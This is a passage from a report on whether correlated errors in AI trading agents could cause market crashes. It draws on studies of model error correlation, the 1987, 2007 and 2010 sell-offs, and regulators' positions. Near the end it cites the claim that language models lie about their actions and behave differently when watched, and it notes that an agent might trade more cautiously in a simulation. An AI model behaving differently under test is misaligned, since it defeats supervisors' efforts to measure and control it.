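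*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) disputes how far this convergence goes, finding that models of text and images share coarse structure but not the overall organisation of their representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the measurements of convergence. Its objection, as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that larger representations leave more room for chance correlations, so some of the apparent convergence may be spurious.

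Coarse agreement might be enough to make traders act together. Two agents that both classify a bank failure as bad news will both try to sell the bank's shares, even if they match it to different past failures. The dispute over the convergence hypothesis is also mainly about models of different kinds of data, such as text and images, whereas most trading agents are language models that learned from similar text. These models could share many errors even if the hypothesis is wrong about text and images.

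Gorbett and colleagues more directly compared what models represent with what they answer. The errors of classifiers that read the models' internal activity had an average correlation of 0.28, against 0.25 for errors in the models' written answers. Models that gave the same wrong answer therefore did not have more varied judgements in their internal activity.

### Forecasts of events and returns

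In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models' estimates were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The correlation is less alarming than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome and so tend to rise and fall together. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is one if the event happened and zero if it did not. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.80. The shared optimism is better evidence of a common bias, because the outcomes cannot create it in this way.

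The same problem affects *Unanimously Bullish*, which reports a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on large US shares. When three models all rate a share Buy, they are all right if it rises and all wrong if it falls. The 0.96 therefore mostly reflects how the models nearly always agreed when all three made a call.

The full set of calls shows more variety, including in how the models responded to a falling market.

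| Model | Buy calls in calm markets | Buy calls after a market fall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 82% | 68% |

The percentages leave out Hold recommendations. DeepSeek became more willing to sell after prices fell, while Claude hardly changed. In a market where some agents used DeepSeek and others used Claude, some would keep buying while others sold. These are one author's records over nine months, so the difference may not last, but it suggests that models can share a bias and still react differently to prices.

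The evidence closest to estimating drift comes from studies of how models extrapolate. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found in ChatGPT the same bias that Gao and colleagues later corrected in Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificial series, Qwen overreacted most when a change had no bearing on the next value and least when changes were permanent. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

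If models learned this habit from people, replacing human traders with AI agents might not add a new error. It could still reduce the variety of opinion, because copies of one model differ much less than people do in how strongly they extrapolate.

The loop gain depends on the size of the models' revisions as well as on their agreement, so a correlation alone would not show how dangerous the habit is. Suppose one model lowers its forecast by 4 points after every 10% fall and another lowers its forecast by 1 point. Their revisions are perfectly correlated, but under the simple position rule the first model's agents would change their target holdings four times as much.

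| Study | Answers compared | Similarity between different models | What it says about drift estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Orders in trading scenarios | Correlation of about 0.48 | Direct evidence on trades, but includes sensible common responses |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates | Correlation of 0.59 | Indirect: the errors can cancel, but the questions concern facts |
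| Spiro | Probabilities of events | Correlation of 0.77 | Indirect, and the shared outcomes inflate it |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Buy and Sell calls | Correlation of 0.96 | Shows a shared preference for buying, not the size of any error |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | Same wrong answer 42% or 60% of the time | Quiz answers only |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Classifications | Correlation of 0.39 | Quiz answers only |
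| Gorbett and colleagues | True-or-false verdicts | Correlation of 0.26 across families | Quiz answers only |

None of these studies measures the correlation between different models' errors in estimating the drift of a share index. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by giving many models the artificial series that Gao and colleagues used, for which the best possible forecast is known.

### Identical models with different expectations

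Trading contests compare what models do with their estimates. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had language models manage portfolios using live prices and news, and found that they differed in risk appetite, choice of assets and how they changed their holdings over time. Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade with. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Alpha Arena publishes profits and losses but no detailed data on how the agents operate, so readers cannot tell from its rankings why the agents' trades agreed or differed.

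Agents with different levels of risk aversion can still sell at the same time. If two agents lower the same estimate by one point, both cut their target holdings, though an agent with twice the other's risk aversion cuts its target by half as much.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that even copies of one model can disagree when they have to predict each other. They simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. When many withdraw, those who stay can lose money. Everyone should withdraw from a very weak fund and nobody from a very strong one. For funds in between, investors do best by doing what the others do, as in the earlier example of an asset that agents can sell for $98.

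The language-model investors were identical and received the same instructions. They made the right choice when the fund was very weak or very strong. In the middle range, some expected the others to withdraw and some expected them to stay, so only part of the group withdrew. The researchers used a language model to identify these expectations from the investors' written reasoning.

The investors became more alike when they received different information. In *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the article, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate signal of the fund's condition. The investors' expectations about each other then converged, and they used nearly the same threshold to decide whether to withdraw. This matches the theory described earlier, in which private signals can leave only one possible outcome for each state of the business. Giving agents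 different data, which spread out the drivers in the traffic experiment, could therefore make investors in a fund act together.

Q-learning programs behaved very differently. When the fund had some risk of default, they all withdrew, causing a run even when the fund was strong and staying would have paid better. Defaults during training had trained them not to stay, through the same flaw that made Dou and colleagues' programs trade too cautiously in noisy markets.

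In the traffic experiment, by contrast, the warning gave the agents a reason to expect others to switch, and nearly all responded the same way. The fund's instructions gave no reason to favour one expectation over the other. Copies of a model may therefore disagree about what other traders will do until a headline or forecast gives them all the same reason to sell.

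## Past sell-offs and what the traders had in common

Tests and simulations can show that models make similar mistakes, but not how similar traders behave in a real panic. Three sell-offs that predate language models offer better evidence of such behavior: the crash of October 1987, the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In each, computers following fixed methods placed many of the orders, and investigators later reconstructed enough of the trading to identify what the traders had in common.

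### October 1987

The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 31% over four trading days in October 1987. On the last of them, Monday the 19th, it fell by 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, two pieces of news on the previous Wednesday started the decline. The US trade deficit turned out to be about $1.5 billion larger than expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely takeover targets collapsed.

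The Task Force blamed much of what followed on portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits a fund's losses by moving its money from shares into cash as prices fall. A formula sets the proportions, regardless of whether shares have become cheap. After a 10% fall in prices, portfolio insurance typically required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio, compared with 2.6% for the investor who estimated the drift in the earlier example. Funds worth $60–90 billion, roughly 2% of the US stock market, used the strategy.

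By Friday evening the formulas had required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. That day, portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of index futures (contracts that track the whole market), and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. A few mutual funds also sold heavily to repay customers withdrawing their money.

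The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that a small number of hedge funds and other active investors anticipated these sales and sold ahead of the insurers, with the prospect of buying back at lower prices. Kohli's replay of past sell-offs leaves out this crash, the clearest historical case of a common selling rule, because it begins in 1998.

The insurers' formulas called for sales of $1.2–1.8 billion for each 1% fall in prices. If their $6 billion of sales caused even a quarter of Monday's decline, each billion lowered prices by about 0.9%. Had the insurers followed their formulas in full, each 1% fall would then have led to sales that lowered prices by roughly another 1.1–1.7%. This is a loop gain of 1.1–1.7, and a market is unstable when the gain is above 1.

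Portfolio insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much on Monday, 19 October 1987, as they did, according to *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 Foresight review for the British government. Its author, the economist Hayne Leland, had co-founded the largest portfolio insurance firm. The firm's trader said during the day that placing all the orders would send the futures market to zero, and colleagues or clients evidently chose to hold some back.

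On Tuesday morning prices bounced and then fell again, and by midday many shares had stopped trading. By then, false rumours that clearing houses (the firms that guarantee trades) were failing had also brought the financial system close to gridlock, which was systemic risk by Ross and colleagues' definition.

At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in index futures, which cut most of the insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is close to an experiment on a selling rule, but not a clean one, because the suspension also hid the very low futures price, which had been frightening people out of buying shares.

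Companies ended the fall that afternoon by announcing that they would buy back more than $6 billion of their own shares. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, down from about 2,250 before the Monday. Leland says the market recovered fully within seven months, but the Dow did not regain its pre-Monday level until early 1989.

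Because the formula dictated their sales, the insurers did not need a shared estimate to sell together.

### When buyers mistake mechanical sales for bad news

The $6 billion that the insurers sold on Monday was about 0.2% of the value of US shares. Leland calculates that selling this much should have lowered prices by about 0.012% in standard models, where investors' estimates of value do not depend on the price. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) explains the larger fall with a model in which investors learn from prices.

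The investors in their model cannot observe what shares are worth. Some have private evidence, and because their trades move the price, everyone else can learn something from the price. A fall in price makes shares cheaper but therefore also lowers the estimate of what they are worth, much as in the filtering models. If the estimate falls almost as far as the price, hardly anyone sees a bargain.

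When the price falls, portfolio insurers sell in response to the price alone. Investors who know about these sales can disregard the part of the fall they cause, but those who don't will suspect that somebody is selling on bad news.

A simplified linear model shows the size of this effect. Suppose investors value a share at $100 and buy one million shares for every dollar by which their estimate exceeds the price. Someone who needs cash sells one million shares. Portfolio insurers, if there are any, sell another 50,000 shares for every dollar the price falls. Investors who suspect bad news lower their estimate by 90 cents for every dollar the price falls.

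| | Investors know the sales carry no news | Investors suspect bad news |
|---|---|---|
| No portfolio insurers | Price falls by $1.00 | Price falls by $10 |
| Portfolio insurers | Price falls by $1.05 | Price falls by $20 |

In the worst case, the price drops to $80 and the estimate to $82. The $2 gap is just enough for investors to buy two million shares, one million from the original seller and one million from the insurers. The selling rule has a loop gain of 0.05 when investors understand what is happening and 0.5 when they don't. If the insurers sold 100,000 shares per dollar, these gains would double to 0.1 and 1. The insurers' selling would still have little effect if investors understood it, but if they didn't, each price drop would cause another just as large.

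The full model has curves instead of straight lines, because insurers sell fastest in the middle of a decline and run out of shares later. The same supply of shares can then be consistent with two stable prices, one high and one low. A slightly larger sale can eliminate the high price, so that the price jumps to the low one, where it can stay even after the extra selling stops.

Some events of 1987 fit this account. Journalists and investors searched for the news they assumed had caused the crash, and according to Foresight, pension funds with plenty of cash stayed out of the market because they feared that others knew something. A year later the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in one day. This was four times what the insurers had sold, but the price hardly moved. Everyone knew the government was selling to privatise the company, but everyone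 also had time to raise the money, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the seller's motive.

A rival theory holds that prices crashed because the traders who normally buy in a decline had run out of capital. If so, prices should have recovered within days, as capital returned, but they didn't. Leland takes this as support for the theory that investors wrongly inferred bad news. The lack of a recovery is equally consistent with shares having been too expensive before the crash, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described the prices of August 1987 as hard to justify by historical standards. Leland also had an interest in the answer, since his theory implies that portfolio insurance would have been nearly harmless if other investors had known how much of it there was.

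The portfolio insurers who sold in 1987 were following a common rule. If the theory is right, the shared error was mainly among the investors who might have bought from them but didn't, because they all drew the same wrong conclusion from the same prices.

### August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use computer models to rank shares, for instance by comparing each company's share price with the book value of its assets. They buy the highest-ranked shares and sell short the lowest-ranked ones, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides are about equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on the fund.

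In the week of 6 August 2007, many such funds suffered losses that their managers had thought practically impossible. Khandani and Lo quote the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A risk model produces a number like that when it estimates a share's future movements from its past ones and does not allow for many similar funds selling at once.

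In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy lost money for three days and made most of it back on the fourth. The table also shows a fund that borrows at no cost to hold four times as much on each side and returns to that ratio every evening.

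| | Tuesday 7 August | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | All four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 long and $1 short per dollar of capital | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% | −1.2% |
| $4 long and $4 short per dollar of capital | −4.6% | −11.3% | −11.4% | +23.7% | −7.4% |

The week was a small disappointment without leverage, but the leveraged fund had lost 25% of its capital by Thursday evening. A fund whose lenders or risk managers forced it to close its positions that night took the full 25% loss, while one that could wait until Friday lost 7%. The first fund's selling also pushed prices further against everyone who held the same shares.

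Khandani and Lo suggest that the sell-off began when one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral after losses elsewhere. The speed of the losses and the size of the price movements support this explanation, as does the rebound. If the funds had been selling because of real news about the companies, there would have been no reason for prices to reverse so quickly.

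Nobody has identified the fund, however, and later evidence complicates the explanation. In the 2011 version of the paper, Khandani and Lo simulate portfolios based on five common ranking methods and find that funds began closing their positions in July and continued until the end of the year. They also use records of individual trades to locate two bursts of selling, the first on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and the second on 6 August from the opening until 1 p.m. Both began with financial companies and the same types of holding, which suggests that someone was liquidating a particular portfolio.

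Khandani and Lo infer that buyers disappeared as well, because market makers withdrew their capital from 8 August. Their evidence is a simulated market-making strategy, which earns money by trading against short-lived price movements. It lost heavily that week but made money before and after. No exchange suspended trading and no authority intervened to end the fall, so it probably stopped because the forced sellers had finished or because other investors found the prices attractive.

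The funds owned the same shares because they shared an estimate, in the form of similar rankings, but there is no sign that a change in that estimate set off the selling. They sold together because they were leveraged. Similar holdings alone gave them no reason to do so, just as a model's constant bias would not. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had got into similar trouble in 1998, when it had debts of more than 25 times its capital and other firms had copied its positions. Its losses threatened its lenders, and the Federal Reserve helped to arrange a rescue. In August 2007 the damage stayed mostly within one kind of fund, partly because the funds were buying some shares while they sold others.

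### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about European government debt, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The two American market regulators traced the start to a single investor who used an algorithm to sell 75,000 index futures, worth more than $4 billion, to protect a portfolio of shares. According to the summary of the official report in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

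The algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on the most intense fifteen seconds, when these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, so the algorithm's 9% target called for selling roughly 5,000 more, even though the fast traders had absorbed almost nothing. This was also a feedback loop, but it worked through trading volume instead of anyone's estimate of value.

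Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined transaction records for the futures market on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which counts against the idea that these traders panicked. But the traders also kept their holdings very small, as usual, so they did not take on the large positions urgently needed to absorb the selling.

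A brief automatic pause in futures trading stopped the fall. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause had worked as intended but disputed the importance of the large order. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled. This defence is weak because volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. The volume consisted largely of fast traders passing the same contracts to each other.

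Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, study how such small sales could have such large effects in several crashes, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010. They measure time in each market by counting trading events instead of seconds, and argue that on this scale the seemingly small imbalances are large enough to explain the crashes. If they are right, Gennotte and Leland's puzzle about 1987 needs less of a special explanation, and mistaken beliefs may account for less of that year's fall.

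Some individual shares traded at absurd prices. An automated order sold shares in the consulting firm Accenture for one cent each that had cost about $40 minutes earlier. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share, had a similar problem on 24 August 2015. Traders were unsure of the prices of the shares inside the funds, so those who would normally have bought a fund when it became too cheap stayed away. That episode is evidence that buyers can disappear during a sell-off, but it provides little evidence about whether the sellers shared an estimate.

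### Estimates, rules and leverage

| | October 1987 | August 2007 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the traders shared | A formula for selling as prices fell | Similar rankings of shares, and leverage | Fast traders' reluctance to hold positions |
| Did it need a common estimate? | Not among the sellers, though one among the buyers may have deepened the fall | Yes, to create the similar holdings | No |
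| Did it need a selling rule or leverage? | Yes, a rule | Yes, leverage | Yes, one seller's rule |
| Length of the fall | Four trading days | Three days | Minutes |
| Recovery | More than a year | Mostly the next day | Mostly the same afternoon |

The three cases support the view that forced or mechanical selling causes crashes, but they are a biased sample. Investigators study crashes, not the months when hundreds of funds shared an estimate and nothing happened, or when the shared estimate kept prices steady. The cases therefore suggest what a crash needs, but not how often a shared estimate leads to one. They also don't rule out that a large enough change in a shared estimate could cause a crash without any rule that makes traders sell.

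In 1987, portfolio insurers placed only about a third of the orders their formulas called for, because people could see what the rest would do to the market. An AI agent with authority to trade would presumably place all of its orders, as the algorithm did in 2010, unless its owner had set a limit.

An agent that wanted to buy could also decide in seconds, while pension funds take days to decide on a large purchase. Agents that ignored other people's trades, as the models in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly did, would not have mistaken the insurers' sales for bad news. But an agent that extrapolated as strongly as the model Gao and colleagues tested would have made the 1987 mistake in an extreme form. If investors on both sides of the market relied on such a model, its extrapolation could deter many buyers just as the selling rules took effect.

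Agents could also avoid the mistake more easily than people could in 1987. A large seller could announce that its sales were mechanical, and every agent could read the notice before placing its next order. This would help only if the agents could tell a true notice from a false one, and the models that sold on a fake headline did not recognize it as fake.

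## AI agents in real markets and what supervisors do

Portfolio insurers managed about 2% of the US stock market in 1987, and investigators could work out from the insurers' formulas how much they wanted to sell. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI agents. Supervisors know roughly how many firms use agents, but not how much money the agents control or what would make them sell.

### Advice, signals and unaided trading

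AI can influence trades in three ways. A chatbot can advise a person, who decides whether to follow the advice. A model can give a fund a signal, such as a score for how favourable the day's news is to each company, which the fund combines with other information. Or an agent can choose and place a trade without human approval.

The best official data on how much authority firms give their agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that these firms commonly use AI but still make limited use of it for autonomous trading. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the figures for agents.

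| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% means about two firms. Their agents might handle a few million pounds if the firms are small brokers, or hundreds of billions if they are large asset managers. The figures also cover every kind of work, so an agent that acts within restrictions may be answering customers' complaints rather than trading.

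Far fewer firms let AI trade. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within the next year, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a *Financial Times* report on the survey. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while. The traders have an interest in saying so, but their view agrees with the survey.

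Findings are similar for capital markets more widely. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly use generative AI. But Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that the industry has no clear definition of agentic AI, so some firms may call a system an "agent" when others would call it a chatbot. The UK survey also leaves out traders whom the UK authorities do not regulate, including individuals who use free software to connect a language model to their brokerage account.

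At present, trading signals produced by AI may matter more than agents that trade on their own. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a type of strategy already in use, in which a language model turns news stories into lists of numbers and a trading program uses them to predict returns. Two funds that license the same language model could share its errors even if neither lets an agent trade. Such sharing is likely to be common, because outside suppliers provide 53% of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances, so a fund may not know what it has in common with its competitors.

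The economist Thierry Foucault argued on a May 2026 panel that AI signals could also reduce the number of independent estimates in the market (transcript in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026). Trading firms can use AI to extract information from other people's trades, which makes original research into companies less profitable. Foucault and two colleagues found that US analysts' short-term profit forecasts have improved, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead have become worse. They link the change to new sources of data, which mostly help with short-term forecasts. Investors with their own long-term estimates are the most likely to buy when a shared error makes shares cheap, so a market with fewer of them would correct such errors more slowly.

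The evidence on retail investors is weaker. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when everyone uses AI to trade* quotes an executive at the investment firm Graystone Capital, who says that 62% of retail investors use AI for investment decisions and that 24% worry about herding. The article gives no source for these figures. Even if they are right, they do not show how many investors act on the AI's advice or how soon.

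Suppose retail investors own 20% of the market, and those who use AI hold 62% of that 20% and all consult the same chatbot. If an update made the chatbot more pessimistic and these AI users all sold 5% of their shares at once, they would sell 0.62% of the market. Under the severe price impact assumed earlier, the price would fall by 3.1%. If only one in ten of them sold, it would fall by 0.31%.

### How large a share would matter

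Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, told the Atlanta Fed panel that AI traders are too few to matter much now. But in a simulation he is working on, the market begins to move in step and has repeated crises once AI traders make up about 6% of it, or even less. He described the work as experimental and gave few details of how the simulated agents trade, so the 6% figure is hard to assess.

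The loop gain also gives an estimate of the threshold. It is proportional to the agents' wealth, so the earlier example shows how much wealth they would need before a fall would no longer stop by itself. That amount depends mostly on how much price history the agents use.

| Years of prices behind the agents' estimate | Agents' wealth at which the loop gain reaches one (share of the market's value) |
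|---|---|
| 16 | 74% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% |

Kedrosky's 6% corresponds to agents that estimate the drift from a little over two years of prices. If selling 1% of the market lowered the price by 1% instead of 5%, every threshold would be five times as high, and agents with a 16-year memory could never reach theirs. A supervisor who knew only how much money agents managed would therefore not know whether the market was near the threshold. The threshold also depends on how strongly agents respond to a fall, which the UK survey does not measure either.

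### Looking for a real case

No investigator seems to have traced a market fall to correlated trading by AI agents. The OECD keeps a public record of harm from AI. Its entry on Sarah Breeden's June warning, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), describes the harm as something that could plausibly happen but hasn't yet.

Software shares sold off early in 2026, partly because investors feared that AI would disrupt the companies' business, according to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The same worry affected private lenders to software firms. Breeden does not suggest that AI agents caused the sales, and human investors could have made all the trades.

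As a case study, Aldridge and Krawciw use another real failure, the forced sale of assets by Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund. They class the fund as discretionary, meaning that people chose its trades. As in August 2007, a fund had to sell to reduce its debts. Such a sale requires neither an AI agent nor an estimate shared with other investors.

AI-driven programs compete for the same profits in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that such programs now find and eliminate opportunities very quickly. His example was betting on which words the US defence secretary would say at a press conference. People bet too much on words they had heard of, so anyone who systematically bet against those words made money. This fits the argument that competition steadies prices, but it is one speaker's anecdote about small markets.

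The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose 100 funds sell the same share within a minute of a headline. Transaction records would show who sold, but not which funds had used a language model, which version they had used, or whether a selling rule had overridden the model's output. If a person had approved each order, the trades would look like human decisions.

With better records, investigators could run the same model on the same inputs again, with and without the headline, and see whether it still sold. This was impossible in 1987. They could also try a different model to see whether the error came from training. But suppliers would have to keep retired models available.

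### Official positions

Breeden wrote in April 2026 that financial firms did not seem to have adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk. She expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In *Agents of change* (2026), her June speech to central bankers in Portugal, she stressed how fast the technology is improving, with the length of software tasks that the best models could complete doubling every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024.

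According to Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, the warning in that speech was about agents that many firms had trained in similar ways on similar data. Because it covers similar training and similar data together, it does not settle whether a greater variety of models would help.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding and closer links between important markets, such as government bonds, as possible future risks. In November 2026 he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).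 This warning was about what agents could do, so it is compatible with his 2025 statement about present use. Collusion is a different problem from shared error, because Dou and colleagues' programs distorted prices even when they had the asset's true value.

In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, Business Quarter reports. It worried that agents could move deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. An agent looking for the best interest rate could empty a customer's account in seconds, and thousands of such agents could cause a bank run even if each did what its owner wanted. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

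Much of the official guidance concerns individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, on matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Such guidance can prevent a badly tested agent from trading, but many firms could follow it and still share an estimate. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even when each firm manages its own risks well. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that harm will shift from single firms to the whole system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

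The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk called for banks to have their models independently validated and to keep monitoring them. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that it was written on the assumption that models behave consistently between reviews, which agents that keep retraining do not. The Graystone executive says that the Fed's new guidance of April 2026 excludes agentic AI. If so, banks lack a standard for reviewing some of their least predictable systems. Including agents would not have addressed correlated trading, however, because reviewers of one bank's model cannot see how many other traders use it.

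The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for systemic risks, issued a report on AI and systemic risk in December 2025. Robin Lumsdaine, who wrote it with three others, chaired the Atlanta Fed panel and asked it whether common AI models could cause new forms of herding, so even specialists were still treating this as an open question in May 2026.

### Human approval

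The main safeguard today is that a person approves each trade. This works if people notice errors that the models share, or at least hesitate, as the portfolio insurers' staff did in 1987. But if 1,000 agents each recommend selling $1 million of shares and the staff reject one recommendation in ten, the firms still sell $900 million, though more slowly.

Keeping a human in the loop may not last either. Breeden said that doing so for every action is unlikely to be realistic and that existing rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

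### Disclosure and oversight of suppliers

If shared estimates are the danger, supervisors need to know which firms use the same models and data. Aldridge and Krawciw found 75 large US money managers that already mention AI in their regulatory filings, but only 24 of them report a formal policy for governing it. Supervisors can't tell from such a mention which model a manager uses or how much money depends on it. A list of models would also omit selling rules. If the common-rules view is right, supervisors should first ask at what loss or volatility each firm's agents must sell.

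The UK can also supervise important suppliers directly, under rules for "critical third parties" that the authorities published in November 2024. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. The government had designated none by April, according to Breeden. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the UK survey.

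These rules mainly cover failures or disruptions in a supplier's service. If a model stops working, agents that depend on it may be unable to trade, which could remove buyers from the market. But a model that keeps running and overestimates the drift by 2 percentage points has not failed in this sense, so the rules do not address the error its users share.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a crisis and asks firms how it would affect them. The Treasury Committee recommended tests specific to AI. Breeden replied that the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios so that its broader stress tests, including those covering the whole financial system, take them into account.

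Stress tests are well suited to the problem if shared selling rules are the danger, because a firm can calculate in advance what a loss limit or a lender's demand would make it sell. They are less suited to language-model agents, which can respond differently to identical inputs. A firm that relied on its written policy to complete the test might wrongly predict what its agents would do.

A supervisor could instead have firms run the scenario through their agents and add up the resulting orders. If a 10% fall led the agents to sell 0.2% of the market, and sales of that size lowered prices by another 1%, the loop gain would be 0.1. Repeating the test after the further fall would show whether the agents were becoming more sensitive, as investors do when they start to doubt that times are good. The result would still depend on an estimate of price impact and would exclude traders outside the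 supervisor's reach.

### Tests of whole populations

Central banks have begun to study how AI agents behave as a group. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will put language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also plans to examine how the agents amplify stress and to test interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

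This approach does not presuppose any of the three positions, and the comparison could help decide between them. If language models without selling rules sold together after prices fell, that would support the concern about shared estimates. If only the managers with fixed rules did so, Kohli's view would look stronger. But the result will depend on what the researchers assume about the other investors, especially how readily they buy when prices fall.

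Kedrosky's team has tried something similar on a small scale, giving language models thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to underreact to serious crises and overreact to trivial events. Agents like these might keep their shares in a crash, the opposite of what Breeden fears, though a rule could still force them to sell. Kedrosky gave the Atlanta Fed panel no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

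Simulations may also be a poor guide to other markets. Foucault and his colleagues let learning algorithms set the price of an asset, and the algorithms settled on uncompetitive prices. The researchers could easily describe this behaviour but found it hard to explain or predict, so it is hard to know how the same algorithms would respond to a new rule. Breeden compared language models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. An agent that recognised a simulation might trade more cautiously in it than in a real market.

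Breeden suggests that this work could also explore how agents' goals might take account of public policy. For instance, a firm could instruct its agent to sell more slowly when the market is short of buyers. But the firm would bear the cost of selling after its competitors, so the measure would probably need to be compulsory.

### Trading halts and kill switches

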